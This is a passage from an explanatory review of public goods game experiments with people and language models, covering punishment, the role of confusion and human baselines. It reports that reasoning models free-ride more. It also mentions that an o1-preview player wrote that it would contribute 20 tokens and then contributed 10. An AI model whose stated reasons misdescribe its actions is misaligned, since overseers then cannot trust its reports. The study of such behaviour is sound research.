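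Real contributions fall more slowly than this. People revise their expectations only partway, giving a weight of about 0.42 to what the others just contributed and 0.57 to their own previous expectation. They also contribute somewhat more than their own tables imply. If four identical players follow the estimates for both habits and start out expecting 10 tokens from one another, they contribute 7.4 tokens in round one, 4.6 in round five and 2.5 in round ten. Their contributions fall by about 0.55 tokens per round, a little less than the 0.64 that Fischbacher and Gächter observed.

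This account assumes that people's tables stay the same while their expectations change. Andreozzi and colleagues asked for a new table in each of ten rounds and found that many people changed theirs. Of those who began by matching their partner exactly, only 30% still did so most often in the last five rounds, while 77% of those who began as free-riders remained free-riders. Conditional cooperators often became free-riders, and the reverse almost never happened. Part of the decline in contributions therefore seems to come from people changing their tables, perhaps because they had misunderstood the game at first and were learning what pays.

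Learning can't be the full explanation either. In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), Andreoni let players finish a game and then restarted it, and cooperation resumed. Somebody who has learned that contributing loses money has no reason to try again, unless they are a conditional cooperator and the restart makes them expect the others to contribute more.

The same experiment weakens the explanation that people contribute early to earn their partners' goodwill. Andreoni gave each player 50 tokens and compared groups of five that stayed together with groups that a computer reshuffled every round. Contributions fell from 24.1 to 5.8 tokens in the fixed groups and from 25.4 to 12.2 in the reshuffled ones. A selfish player has more reason to contribute in a fixed group, but here those groups contributed less. Fixed groups contributed more in Zelmer's pooled data and in the first round of the experiments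 by Gächter and colleagues, so Andreoni's result is probably the exception.

### Costly punishment

A conditional cooperator in the standard game can respond to a free-rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; final version 2000) let players punish individuals. The experiment kept the four players, 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6, but added a second stage to each round. After seeing what each member had contributed, a player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point took away 10% of the target's first-stage earnings. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, and three cost 4, rising to 30 tokens for ten points.

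The 112 students each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in fixed groups and some in groups that changed every round. The computer shuffled the order of contributions on the screen so that nobody could build a reputation or take revenge for earlier rounds. If everyone were selfish, the punishment stage would have no effect, because punishing costs tokens, so nobody would do it and potential free-riders would not be deterred.

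Punishment raised contributions a great deal. Without it, between 53% and 75% of the students contributed nothing in the final round, and the rest contributed little. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of the students contributed all 20 tokens even in the final round. Players received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below those of the others.

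Students in fixed groups might have punished others to earn more in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter's follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), ruled out this motive by ensuring that none of its 240 students met the same person twice. Even so, 84% of them punished someone at least once. Punishers paid with their own money, and any resulting increase in contributions benefited only strangers. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free-riders.

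Disapproval without a fine is cheaper for everybody than a fine, but it sustains cooperation less well over the long term. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) attributes this to habituation, in which people learn over time that disapproval doesn't affect what they earn.

### Who pays for punishment, and when it is worth it

Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors earn 24 tokens each and the free-rider earns 44. Each contributor then assigns two points to the free-rider. The six points reduce the free-rider's earnings by 60%, to 17.6 tokens, and assigning them leaves each punisher with 22. The free-rider now has less than the 32 tokens that contributing would have earned.

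The contributors face a second dilemma over who does the punishing. If one of them holds back and the other two assign three points each, the free-rider loses just as much. But the two punishers pay 4 tokens each and end with 20, while the one who held back keeps 24 and benefits equally if the free-rider starts contributing. Punishing is therefore also a public good. Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *Cooperation without punishment*, describe people who contribute but leave the punishing to others as second-order free-riders, and note that peer punishment stops working when they dominate the population. The problem eases if the threat of punishment works, because once everyone contributes there is nobody to punish, and being willing to punish costs nothing.

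Punishment also reduces the group's total earnings. In the example with three punishers, the total falls from 116 tokens to 83.6, barely above the 80 the group would have had if nobody had contributed. If the free-rider contributes everything from then on, the group earns 12 tokens more per round than if it had tolerated the free-riding, so it takes three rounds to make up the loss. If the punishment happens in the last round, the group can't make up the loss. But tolerating a free-rider may lead the others to stop contributing too. If contributions would otherwise have fallen to zero, full cooperation earns the group 48 tokens more per round, which makes up the loss in one round.

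Punishment is therefore more likely to benefit the group in a long game. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment raised contributions in both, but it left groups better off only in the 50-round game, where they had time to recover what they spent on punishment at the start.

### Punishing the cooperators

Whom people punish varies by city. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Participants played the same four-player game for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, nearly all punishment went to players who had contributed less than the punisher. In others, including Athens and Muscat, players also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed as much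 as the punisher or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. Some of it looked like revenge for being punished in earlier rounds.

The option to punish did little to increase cooperation where antisocial punishment was common. When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from under 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to about 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. Fehr and Gächter's finding that punishment sustains cooperation therefore applies to Zurich and similar places, and an experimenter elsewhere could have reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

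Battu and Rahwan point out that even punishment aimed only at free-riders doesn't distinguish people who free-ride out of selfishness from those who do so only because others do.

### Choosing whether to have sanctions

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whether the players could punish. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let the players choose. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 students chose between a group without sanctions and one in which members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the punished member.

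Only about a third of the students chose the group with sanctions at first. Contributions were higher there from the beginning, but its members initially earned less because they were paying for punishment. As the free-riders in that group began to contribute, its earnings rose above those in the other group, where contributions were falling towards zero, and students began to switch. By the end, more than nine in ten students had joined the group with sanctions, and they were contributing almost everything. Many had been free-riders in the other group but contributed as soon as they moved, which we would not expect if being a free-rider were a fixed trait.

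The experiment also shows how the second-order problem can shrink. Newcomers often began punishing as well as contributing, and punishing became cheap as free-riding declined. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later gave groups of language models the same choice.

### Choosing a human baseline

Because people's contributions vary this much with the design, there is no single human benchmark for an AI agent. A model that contributes 40% of its endowment on average gives more than the Arizona students did with a marginal per-capita return of 0.3 (26%) and less than they did with 0.75 (58%). A comparison should match group size as well as the multiplier, since at a multiplier of 3 those students contributed 57% in groups of 4 and 33% in groups of 10.

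The number of rounds matters almost as much. People contribute about half of their endowment in the first round, but in the pooled data their average over ten rounds is nearer 38%, so a model's ten-round average is better compared with the second figure. Comparing round by round is better still, because a model that gives 38% every time matches the human average but does something people rarely do. The models and people also need the same information about when the game ends.

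Most of the people in these experiments were students, and both Zurich studies of conditional cooperation excluded economics students. Other groups can behave differently. In *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, Harbaugh and Krause (2000) found that younger children tended to contribute more as the rounds went on, while older children contributed less, as adults do. In the Arizona games, students who had taken part before contributed 37% on average, compared with 47% for newcomers. Experienced players may be the fairer comparison for a language model whose training data included descriptions of the game, since it is not clearly a newcomer.

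Stakes are harder to match, because the 44 students in Zurich earned an average of about $21 and a model earns nothing. Within limits, the type of reward may not matter much. When Isaac, Walker and Williams paid students in course credit instead of cash, contributions differed significantly in only one round. But students still want course credit, so we can't infer from this how people would play for points that are worth nothing to them.

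Small differences in procedure can also make a comparison unfair. The Zurich students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could play, and experimenters seldom require this of a model. Asking a model to predict the other players' contributions before it chooses may change how much it contributes, since people in Zelmer's data who had to state their expectations first contributed less.

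A human average combines different types of people. The 44 students in Zurich contributed 6.7 tokens on average without knowing what the others would do, but the conditional cooperators among them averaged 8.4 and the free-riders 2.0. Four copies of one model that each contribute 6.7 tokens would match the human mean without resembling either type. To find out whether a model plays like a person, an experimenter has to measure how its contributions change with its partners' contributions and compare that pattern with people's.

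## How far human contributions reflect misunderstanding

Economists disagree about why people contribute as much as they do. Some believe most contributors care about fairness or the other players, while others believe many would rather keep their tokens but have misunderstood the payoffs. The usual decline in contributions can't show which is right, because either disappointment with partners or learning about the payoffs could produce it.

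It is hard to tell how far human contributions reflect misunderstanding, because mistakes in the standard game look like generosity. The selfish choice is to contribute zero, so an error can only raise the contribution, and Harbaugh and Krause note that any mistake will therefore count as altruism. Suppose three selfish players contribute nothing and a fourth, equally selfish but confused by the instructions, picks a contribution from 0 to 20 tokens at random. That pick averages 10 tokens, or 12.5% of the group's endowment, although no one in the group cares about the others. If all four picked at random, they would contribute 50% on average, almost exactly what people contribute in round one. An average near one half is therefore not, on its own, evidence of kindness. People don't actually choose at random, though. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*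 reports contributions that were clearly not spread evenly over the range.

### Paying players by rank

One way to measure confusion is to remove the reasons for being kind and see how much people still contribute. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) did this with 120 students in groups of five. Each student had 60 tokens per round, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.5. A computer reshuffled the groups in each of the ten rounds. Forty students played the usual game. Another 40 were paid by their rank within the group, from 95 cents a round for the highest earnings to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the total payout was fixed, so a group could gain nothing by cooperating. A third set of 40 saw their ranks but were paid in the usual way, because seeing the ranks might change behavior by itself.

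| Condition | Mean contribution | Students contributing something in an average round |
|---|---|---|
| Usual game | 44% | 72% |
| Usual payment, ranks shown | 23% | 57% |
| Payment by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni attributes the 26% who contributed when paid by rank to confusion. When students saw their ranks but were paid by their earnings, 57% contributed, and he attributes the increase to kindness. Without ranks, 72% contributed. This further increase could reflect confusion or kindness, since seeing the ranks may have made the incentives clearer or made the students more competitive. Averaged over the rounds, confusion explains between 33% and 57% of decisions to contribute, and kindness explains the rest. Confusion's share fell from at least 81% in round one to perhaps as little as 14% in round ten.

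These figures may overstate confusion, because payment by rank makes the game more complicated and any remaining selflessness counts as a mistake. One student who understood the incentives free-rode for five rounds, then switched to contributing everything to "give others a chance", and was counted as confused.

### Playing with computers

The more common test replaces the other players with computers. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, a person who contributes 20 tokens loses 12 overall, and the other three players gain 24 between them. If the other three are computers, the person still loses 12 but nobody receives the 24. Contributions under these conditions therefore can't be an informed attempt to help partners.

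*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared 20 students who played in groups of four people with 32 students who each played with three computers. Players had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the marginal per-capita return was again 0.5. The experimenters fixed the computers' contributions in advance and told the students the total before the students chose, so that nobody would try to influence the computers. Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. If confusion is equally common in both conditions, it accounts for 54% of contributions in the all-human game.

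Contributions fell from 46% to 14% of the endowment when students played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with people. Houser and Kurzban conclude that declining confusion can explain the whole decline in the ordinary game. But subtracting the computer figures from the human ones implies that giving out of concern for others rose from 16% of the endowment to 37%, which seems unlikely. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that students in the computer condition may have learned faster because their game was more transparent. The experiment also had only five human groups, and their contributions fell unusually little, so it is better evidence of how common confusion is than of why contributions decline.

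Experiments with computer partners also cast doubt on the tables that players fill in for the strategy method. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they fill in these tables for computers as they do with human partners. About half were "conditional cooperators", although they had nobody to cooperate with. People who misunderstood the payoffs contributed more.

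That experiment was small and relied on comparisons with other studies. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) repeated it with 845 people, who each filled in one table for human partners and another for computers that contributed at random.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution over the whole table | 34% | 30% |
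| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |

A fair-minded person who understood the game would match human partners and give computers nothing. Only 7% of participants did this, while 65% matched both. In one version the tables were pre-filled with zeros, but 70% of the 64 people who received them changed some of the zeros for computers, at a cost to themselves. Many participants may have believed that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute, as it does in some other games. If so, the fact that their contributions rose with those of others isn't evidence that they wanted to be fair.

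### What players learn from

In an ordinary repeated game, players see both what the group contributed and what they earned, so a decline in contributions could be a response to either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two by varying what players saw after each round. The 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with the usual 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6.

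| Information after each round | Groups | Decline per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Contributions in the group | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

The comparison between the second row and the last is the most informative. A player who contributed 5 tokens and learns that the group averaged 10 can work out that they earned 31, so displaying the 31 gives no new information to someone who understands the game. Yet contributions fell much faster when the screen displayed players' earnings. The players had apparently not worked out their payoffs, although the display may also have drawn their attention to money.

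Burton-Chellew and Guérin say that seeing others' contributions has a small or negligible effect, but their data don't rule out a larger one. With only 21 groups in the no-information condition, the 95% confidence interval includes an extra decline of up to 2.2 points per round. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2012), which also restricted what players knew, concluded that simple learning can't produce the pattern that other economists attribute to conditional cooperators.

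Burton-Chellew and West looked for signs of learning in their 237 pooled games. They reasoned that players learn slowly when their partners' choices drown out the effect of their own. In the four-player game, a player's own choice can change their payoff by 12 tokens, and the other three can change it by 24. The player therefore controls one third of the possible range. For a marginal per-capita return r and a group of N players, the share is

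> influence = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + r × (N − 1))

To see how confused people would behave, the researchers had 216 people put coins into a black box for 16 rounds without telling them that other players affected what came out. When players controlled 43% of the range of possible payouts, contributions fell from 46% to 15%. When they controlled 11% or 12%, contributions ended just above 50%. Contributions in the published games also tended to fall faster when players had more control.

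This suggests another reason why the Arizona students described earlier kept contributing at a return of 0.75. Each student controlled only 10% of the range of their possible earnings in groups of 4, and 4% in groups of 10, so they could hardly have noticed what contributing cost them. But helping others also costs less at that return. Burton-Chellew and West tested several models of concern for others and found that none fitted as well as learning. However, their models assume that the mix of free-riders and conditional cooperators stays the same whatever the return, and people who care somewhat about others might well free-ride at 0.3 and contribute at 0.75.

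### Does passing a quiz prove understanding?

If confusion is the problem, better training should remove it. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer every quiz question correctly before playing. They then asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most in a single round if the others have contributed 30 tokens. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood. Participants also contributed more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types differed between these two conditions. Wang and colleagues concluded that concern for others plays a crucial role in cooperation.

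Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of participants in the second experiment had failed the question from the 2016 study. The question was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute, and the correct answer is no. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked almost the same question in Lausanne, 75% did not answer correctly, so the stricter quiz doesn't seem to have helped with this point.

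Both questions rest on the same logic, but a person can pass the first and fail the second. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their own choice can influence the others within a round. The first question would not detect this belief, because it states what the others have already contributed. Some participants may also have misread the second question as asking whether their earnings depend on the others, which is true. The 74% could therefore include people who understood the game. But Strømland and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 2,042 people, in which about 40% failed a question like the one Wang and colleagues used, even after passing a quiz. The 2.5% to 4% figure is therefore probably not typical.

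Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so they could not show that their quiz had reduced confusion. Participants had also contributed substantial amounts to computers despite the quiz. Wang and colleagues' *Reply to Strømland et al.* argues that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and their *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* takes much the same position. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it leaves open how much confusion there was in earlier ones.

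Longer explanations don't reliably help people understand the game. In an online experiment reported in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43% of people who read short instructions could identify both the best choice for themselves and the best choice for the group. The share was 32% among those who read long instructions with numerical examples and 51% among those who used an interactive tool.

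Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some of their 93 students that contributing nothing would earn them the most, and explained why. In a single round, these students still contributed 8.0 of 20 tokens, compared with 9.2 among students who received the standard instructions. The difference was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of at least about 3.8 tokens, or 41% of the standard group's contribution. The students who read the explanation also did not do significantly better on the quiz. They may have already understood the game, or they may not have taken in the explanation. The result suggests that many people contribute even after reading that it costs them money.

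### Do people treat computers like people?

A person might understand the payoffs and still contribute out of habit when playing with computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason people contribute in this situation. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* offers some support for this. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with a computer about as much as with a person, but less with a roulette wheel. However, they knew nothing about how the computer would choose, whereas participants in the public goods experiments knew that the computers' choices were random or fixed in advance.

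Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply to the habit explanation that if a habit of cooperating carries over to computers, it probably carries over to anonymous strangers in a laboratory too, in which case contributions to those strangers don't show a considered wish to help them. They also doubt that dry written instructions about computers would trigger strong social instincts.

The black-box experiments avoid the objection because players don't know that they have any partners. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned to contribute less even when the hidden partners were computers choosing at random. But withholding the rules confuses everyone, so these experiments show how people play when they are confused, without showing how many people are confused in an ordinary game.

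In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) used only human players. In one version, players filled in their tables according to the average of three random numbers unrelated to their partners' contributions. They had no reason to match this average, yet they contributed more when it was higher, and the slope was about two-thirds as steep as in the ordinary version. When different people played each version, the slope was 59% as steep, or 45% among those who clearly understood the instructions. Some of this may be anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by a number one has just seen, rather than confusion about payoffs.

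| Experiment | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Share of decisions to contribute due to confusion | 33–57% |
| Houser and Kurzban | Contributions to computers relative to people | 54% |
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | The same ratio with the strategy method | 89% |
| Katuščák and Miklánek | Share of matching that remains when the number is irrelevant | 45–67% |

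The estimates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. All of them suggest that a large part of apparent cooperation would occur even if contributing helped nobody. But participants also gave more to people than to computers in each of the direct comparisons, so the evidence supports a mixture of misunderstanding and concern for others, in proportions that depend on the instructions, the round and the method. A language model that contributes half of its endowment in round one may therefore match human mistakes as much as human kindness, and experimenters can check this with a game in which contributing helps nobody.

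### Moving the selfish choice away from zero

Experimenters can also keep mistakes from all counting as cooperation, for example by setting the multiplier above the group size, which makes full contribution the selfish choice. Burton-Chellew and West found ten such games, with 255 players, in which people started by contributing only about 66%. Kindness can't explain the missing third, so it must reflect mistakes or a wish to hold others back. Mistakes still go in only one direction, but here they lower contributions and so look like selfishness.

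A better remedy is to put the selfish optimum between contributing nothing and contributing everything. Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and every contributed token still returns 0.4 to each member, but the private account now pays 20 − c²/50 to a player who contributes c. Each token then costs the player more than the last. A selfish player should contribute ten tokens, because the tenth costs 0.38 and returns 0.40, while the eleventh costs 0.42 and returns the same 0.40.

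| Own contribution | Private account | Return from own contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 2 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 15 | 15.5 | 6 | 21.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The others' contributions add the same amount to every row, so a selfish player should contribute 10 whatever they do. The dilemma remains, because each player earns 34 tokens if all four contribute 10 and 44 if all four contribute 20. Suppose two of four selfish players misjudge the best choice by 5 tokens, one upwards and one downwards. They contribute 15 and 5, and the group average stays at 10. In the standard game, the player who errs downwards can't contribute less than zero and the other contributes 5, which raises the average from zero to 1.25. Even players who choose at random average 10 in the new game, so an average of 14 would be much better evidence of concern for others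 than it is in the standard game.

This design has drawbacks. A player who is off by 5 tokens loses only half a token, so they have little reason to think carefully. If people confuse what is best for the group with what is best for themselves, their errors will still push the average up. The average can also hide errors. If two players contribute nothing and two contribute everything, the average is 10, the same as in a perfectly selfish group. In most games of this kind, unlike this example, the best choice depends on what the others do, which makes individual mistakes harder to identify.

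Andreoni warns that random errors can hide kindness in such games. In one of his earlier experiments, some players paid a tax that went into the public good. Selfish players should have offset the tax by contributing less, leaving the total unchanged. The total was significantly higher with the tax, which is a sign of kindness, but neither condition differed significantly from the selfish prediction. An experimenter who had run only one condition might have concluded that the players were selfish.

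## Reasoning and free-riding in groups of identical AI models

If mistakes about the payoffs raise contributions, a player who works the payoffs out carefully should contribute less. Researchers can test a version of this prediction by comparing ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. In two experiments from 2025, reasoning models free-rode far more than ordinary ones. But neither experiment shows that reasoning was the cause, and comparisons within a single model have since given mixed results.

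### Seven copies and a choice of rules

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let students choose whether to have sanctions. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Each player joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its own group's pool. The program multiplies each pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members.
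3. Each player receives another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions can spend theirs on one another. A reward costs the giver 1 token and adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, while a punishment costs 1 and takes away 3. Players keep whatever they don't spend.

If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each player earns 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes or punishes, each earns 40.

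The experiment tested four non-reasoning models and five reasoning set-ups. All five reasoning set-ups used OpenAI models, and three were o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
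| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than any of the five reasoning set-ups. The ordinary models contributed 15.4 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 for the reasoning set-ups.

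Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models' behavior over the 15 rounds into four patterns. All four ordinary models became more cooperative over time. o1-mini became less cooperative and ended up contributing nothing. o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed. In one medium-effort run, every player kept contributing exactly 10 tokens and justified this by pointing out that the others had done the same. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and free-riding.

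One o1-mini player's written reasons show how its free-riding began. In round one it joined the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens. The others punished it, and its payoff was about −10.7 tokens. In round two it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. By round six it was citing the punishment as its reason for staying away from the group with sanctions.

### Why high contributions did not always pay

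Group welfare in this game depends on two things, contributions and punishment. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the players' combined earnings, whichever group it goes to. Rewards only move tokens from one player to another. A punishment token costs the group 4, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. It follows that

> average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average number of punishment tokens

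The first two terms give what a model's players would have earned if they had contributed the same amounts and never punished. Any shortfall must be the cost of punishment.

| Model | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.16 |
| o1-mini | 43.23 | 39.83 | 3.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.23 | 46.83 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.93 | 41.40 | 7.53 |
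| o3-mini, high effort | 47.54 | 36.95 | 10.59 |

At high effort, o3-mini's contributions created about 7.5 tokens per player per round, and its punishments destroyed about 10.6. Each player used about 2.6 punishment tokens per round, which reduced the group of seven's total payoff by 74 tokens every round. The players would have done better by neither contributing nor punishing, which would have left each with 40 tokens per round. The cumulative payoffs in the paper imply slightly smaller losses for Llama and GPT-4o-mini, but the order stays the same.

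The models therefore rank differently by contribution than by welfare. GPT-4o contributed 5 tokens less than Llama and earned more. o3-mini at low effort contributed 9.3 tokens and earned more than GPT-4o-mini, which contributed 14.9. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that the ordinary models earned more than the reasoning models, which is true on average, but GPT-4o-mini is an exception.

### Rewards instead of punishment

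The students in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments. The ratio of punishments to rewards was highest for o3-mini at high effort, at 0.88. It was 0.06 for Llama and zero for GPT-4o. Llama punished very little but contributed about as much as the students, who averaged 18.3 tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence. The ratio isn't enough to tell, because it also depends on how much there is to punish. When seven copies of Llama all contribute 20 tokens, there are no free-riders to punish. One of Llama's written plans was to reward every player equally. If all seven do that, each gets back what it gave, so the rewards don't change anyone's payoff. An experimenter would have to put free-riders in Llama's group to find out how it treats them.

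Sanctions also make high contributions weaker evidence of generosity. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens costs a player about 15.4 tokens after its share of the pool. If each of the other six would give a non-contributor one punishment token, a player who contributes nothing would lose 18 tokens. If each would instead give a full contributor three reward tokens, that player would gain 18. A selfish player who expects either response should contribute everything.

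### Most of the free-riding happened where nobody could punish it

Players free-rode about as often as they chose the group without sanctions, though this is not obvious from the results table. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, players made 31 of their 105 contribution decisions in the group without sanctions, and 31 of the 105 contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. For o1-preview the two numbers are 55 and 54. For o1-mini, over five runs, they are 378 and 364 out of 525. The totals alone don't prove that these were the same decisions, but the players' written reasons suggest that most of them were. One o1-preview player noted that everyone in the group without sanctions had contributed zero in rounds six to eight, while members of the other group had regularly contributed 20.

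Many of Gürerk's students also free-rode only while they were in the group without sanctions. But o1-mini moved away from sanctions over time, while nearly all the students moved towards them.

This also weakens the comparison between Llama and o1-mini. Llama's players chose the group without sanctions only twice in 525 decisions, DeepSeek-V3's 8 times and GPT-4o's 13 times. These three models' high averages come almost entirely from a game with sanctions, whereas o1-mini's low average comes mostly from a game without them. Only GPT-4o-mini gives much evidence of how an ordinary model plays without sanctions. Its players made 216 decisions in that group and never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. That is a real difference from o1-mini, but the evidence comes from only one model. To compare all the models fairly, an experimenter would need to assign players to the groups.

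Letting players choose causes another difficulty because it changes group sizes and therefore incentives. The multiplier stays at 1.6 regardless of group size. When two players share a pool, each gets back 0.8 of a token per token contributed, so a player who contributes all 20 loses only 4. A lone member gets back 1.6 per token and gains 12 by contributing everything. One o1-preview player worked this out in round 14 and gave it as a reason to contribute 20. This would appear in the data as a high contribution, even though the player had nobody to cooperate with.

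### Runs, prompts and robustness checks

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each because of the cost, so the "unstable" pattern is based on only two games. o3-mini at high effort had a payoff of 36.95 in its one game, and might well have avoided the punishment in another. They collected the data between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones.

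The prompt isn't neutral, even though it gives no goal. It opens by telling the model that it is in a public goods game, which may lead the model to recall textbook accounts of such games. It shows each player its cumulative payoff, and the sample history also includes the player's rank. Students in Andreoni's experiment contributed much less when they could see their ranks, although rank didn't affect their pay. All the models saw the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the gap between them, but some may have taken the rank as a cue to compete while others ignored it.

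The ordinary models did some reasoning too. When choosing a group, every model was told to "reason deeply" and had to give its reasons before its choice. The experiment compared models trained to reason at length with models told to reason briefly, and had no condition without reasoning.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the design by varying it for Llama and o1-mini, with one run for each change.

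| Version | Llama, share contributed | o1-mini, share contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 27% |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 94% | 20% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94% | 7% |
| Punishment takes 1 token instead of 3 | 94% | 31% |
| Punishment costs 3 tokens instead of 1 | 92% | 17% |
| Endowment of 10 | 95% | 50% |
| Endowment of 40 | 86% | 15% |

Llama contributed more than o1-mini in every version, so the gap between them doesn't depend on one choice of settings. But these two models were already the furthest apart, and the checks can't show whether the smaller gaps between the others would hold too. Each version was run only once, so o1-mini's drop to 7% at the higher multiplier could easily be chance.

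Another check replaced the public goods game with a story about members of a community investing in a project. Llama played as before, while the share of o1-mini's contributions at or below 5 tokens fell from 69% to 46%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the wording made no significant difference. One run can't establish that, and a drop this large would matter if it were real. The story also told players that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, so the change went beyond renaming the game.

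### What the written reasons add

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the players' written reasons into 15 categories. Among the four models that became more cooperative, 92% of the reasons for a contribution included an argument about encouraging cooperation, compared with 28% for o1-mini. Free-riding came up in 0.1% of the four models' reasons and 28% of o1-mini's. The researchers take this as a sign that the two kinds of player reason differently about the game.

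Of the reasons the cooperative models gave, 85% also mentioned maximising their own payoffs. One Llama player wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back fewer than 5 of them. The player also mentioned that others might respond with rewards, which could make the claim true. Without rewards, the claim is the same mistake that many people make, and it raises contributions in the same way. Written reasons are uncertain evidence of why a player made a choice. In one round, an o1-preview player wrote that it was contributing 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

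### Adding reasoning steps to a single decision

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a much simpler game, which avoids the problems that sanctions create. Four players have 100 points each and either contribute all of them or keep them. The pool is doubled and split equally, so contributing lowers a player's own total by 50 points and raises each other player's by 50. The prompt again sets no goal. It describes a single decision and adds that any future interaction is uncertain.

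The first experiment used only GPT-4o and varied how much it wrote before choosing whether to contribute. Without added reasoning, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, having the model answer, reflect on the outcomes and answer again lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

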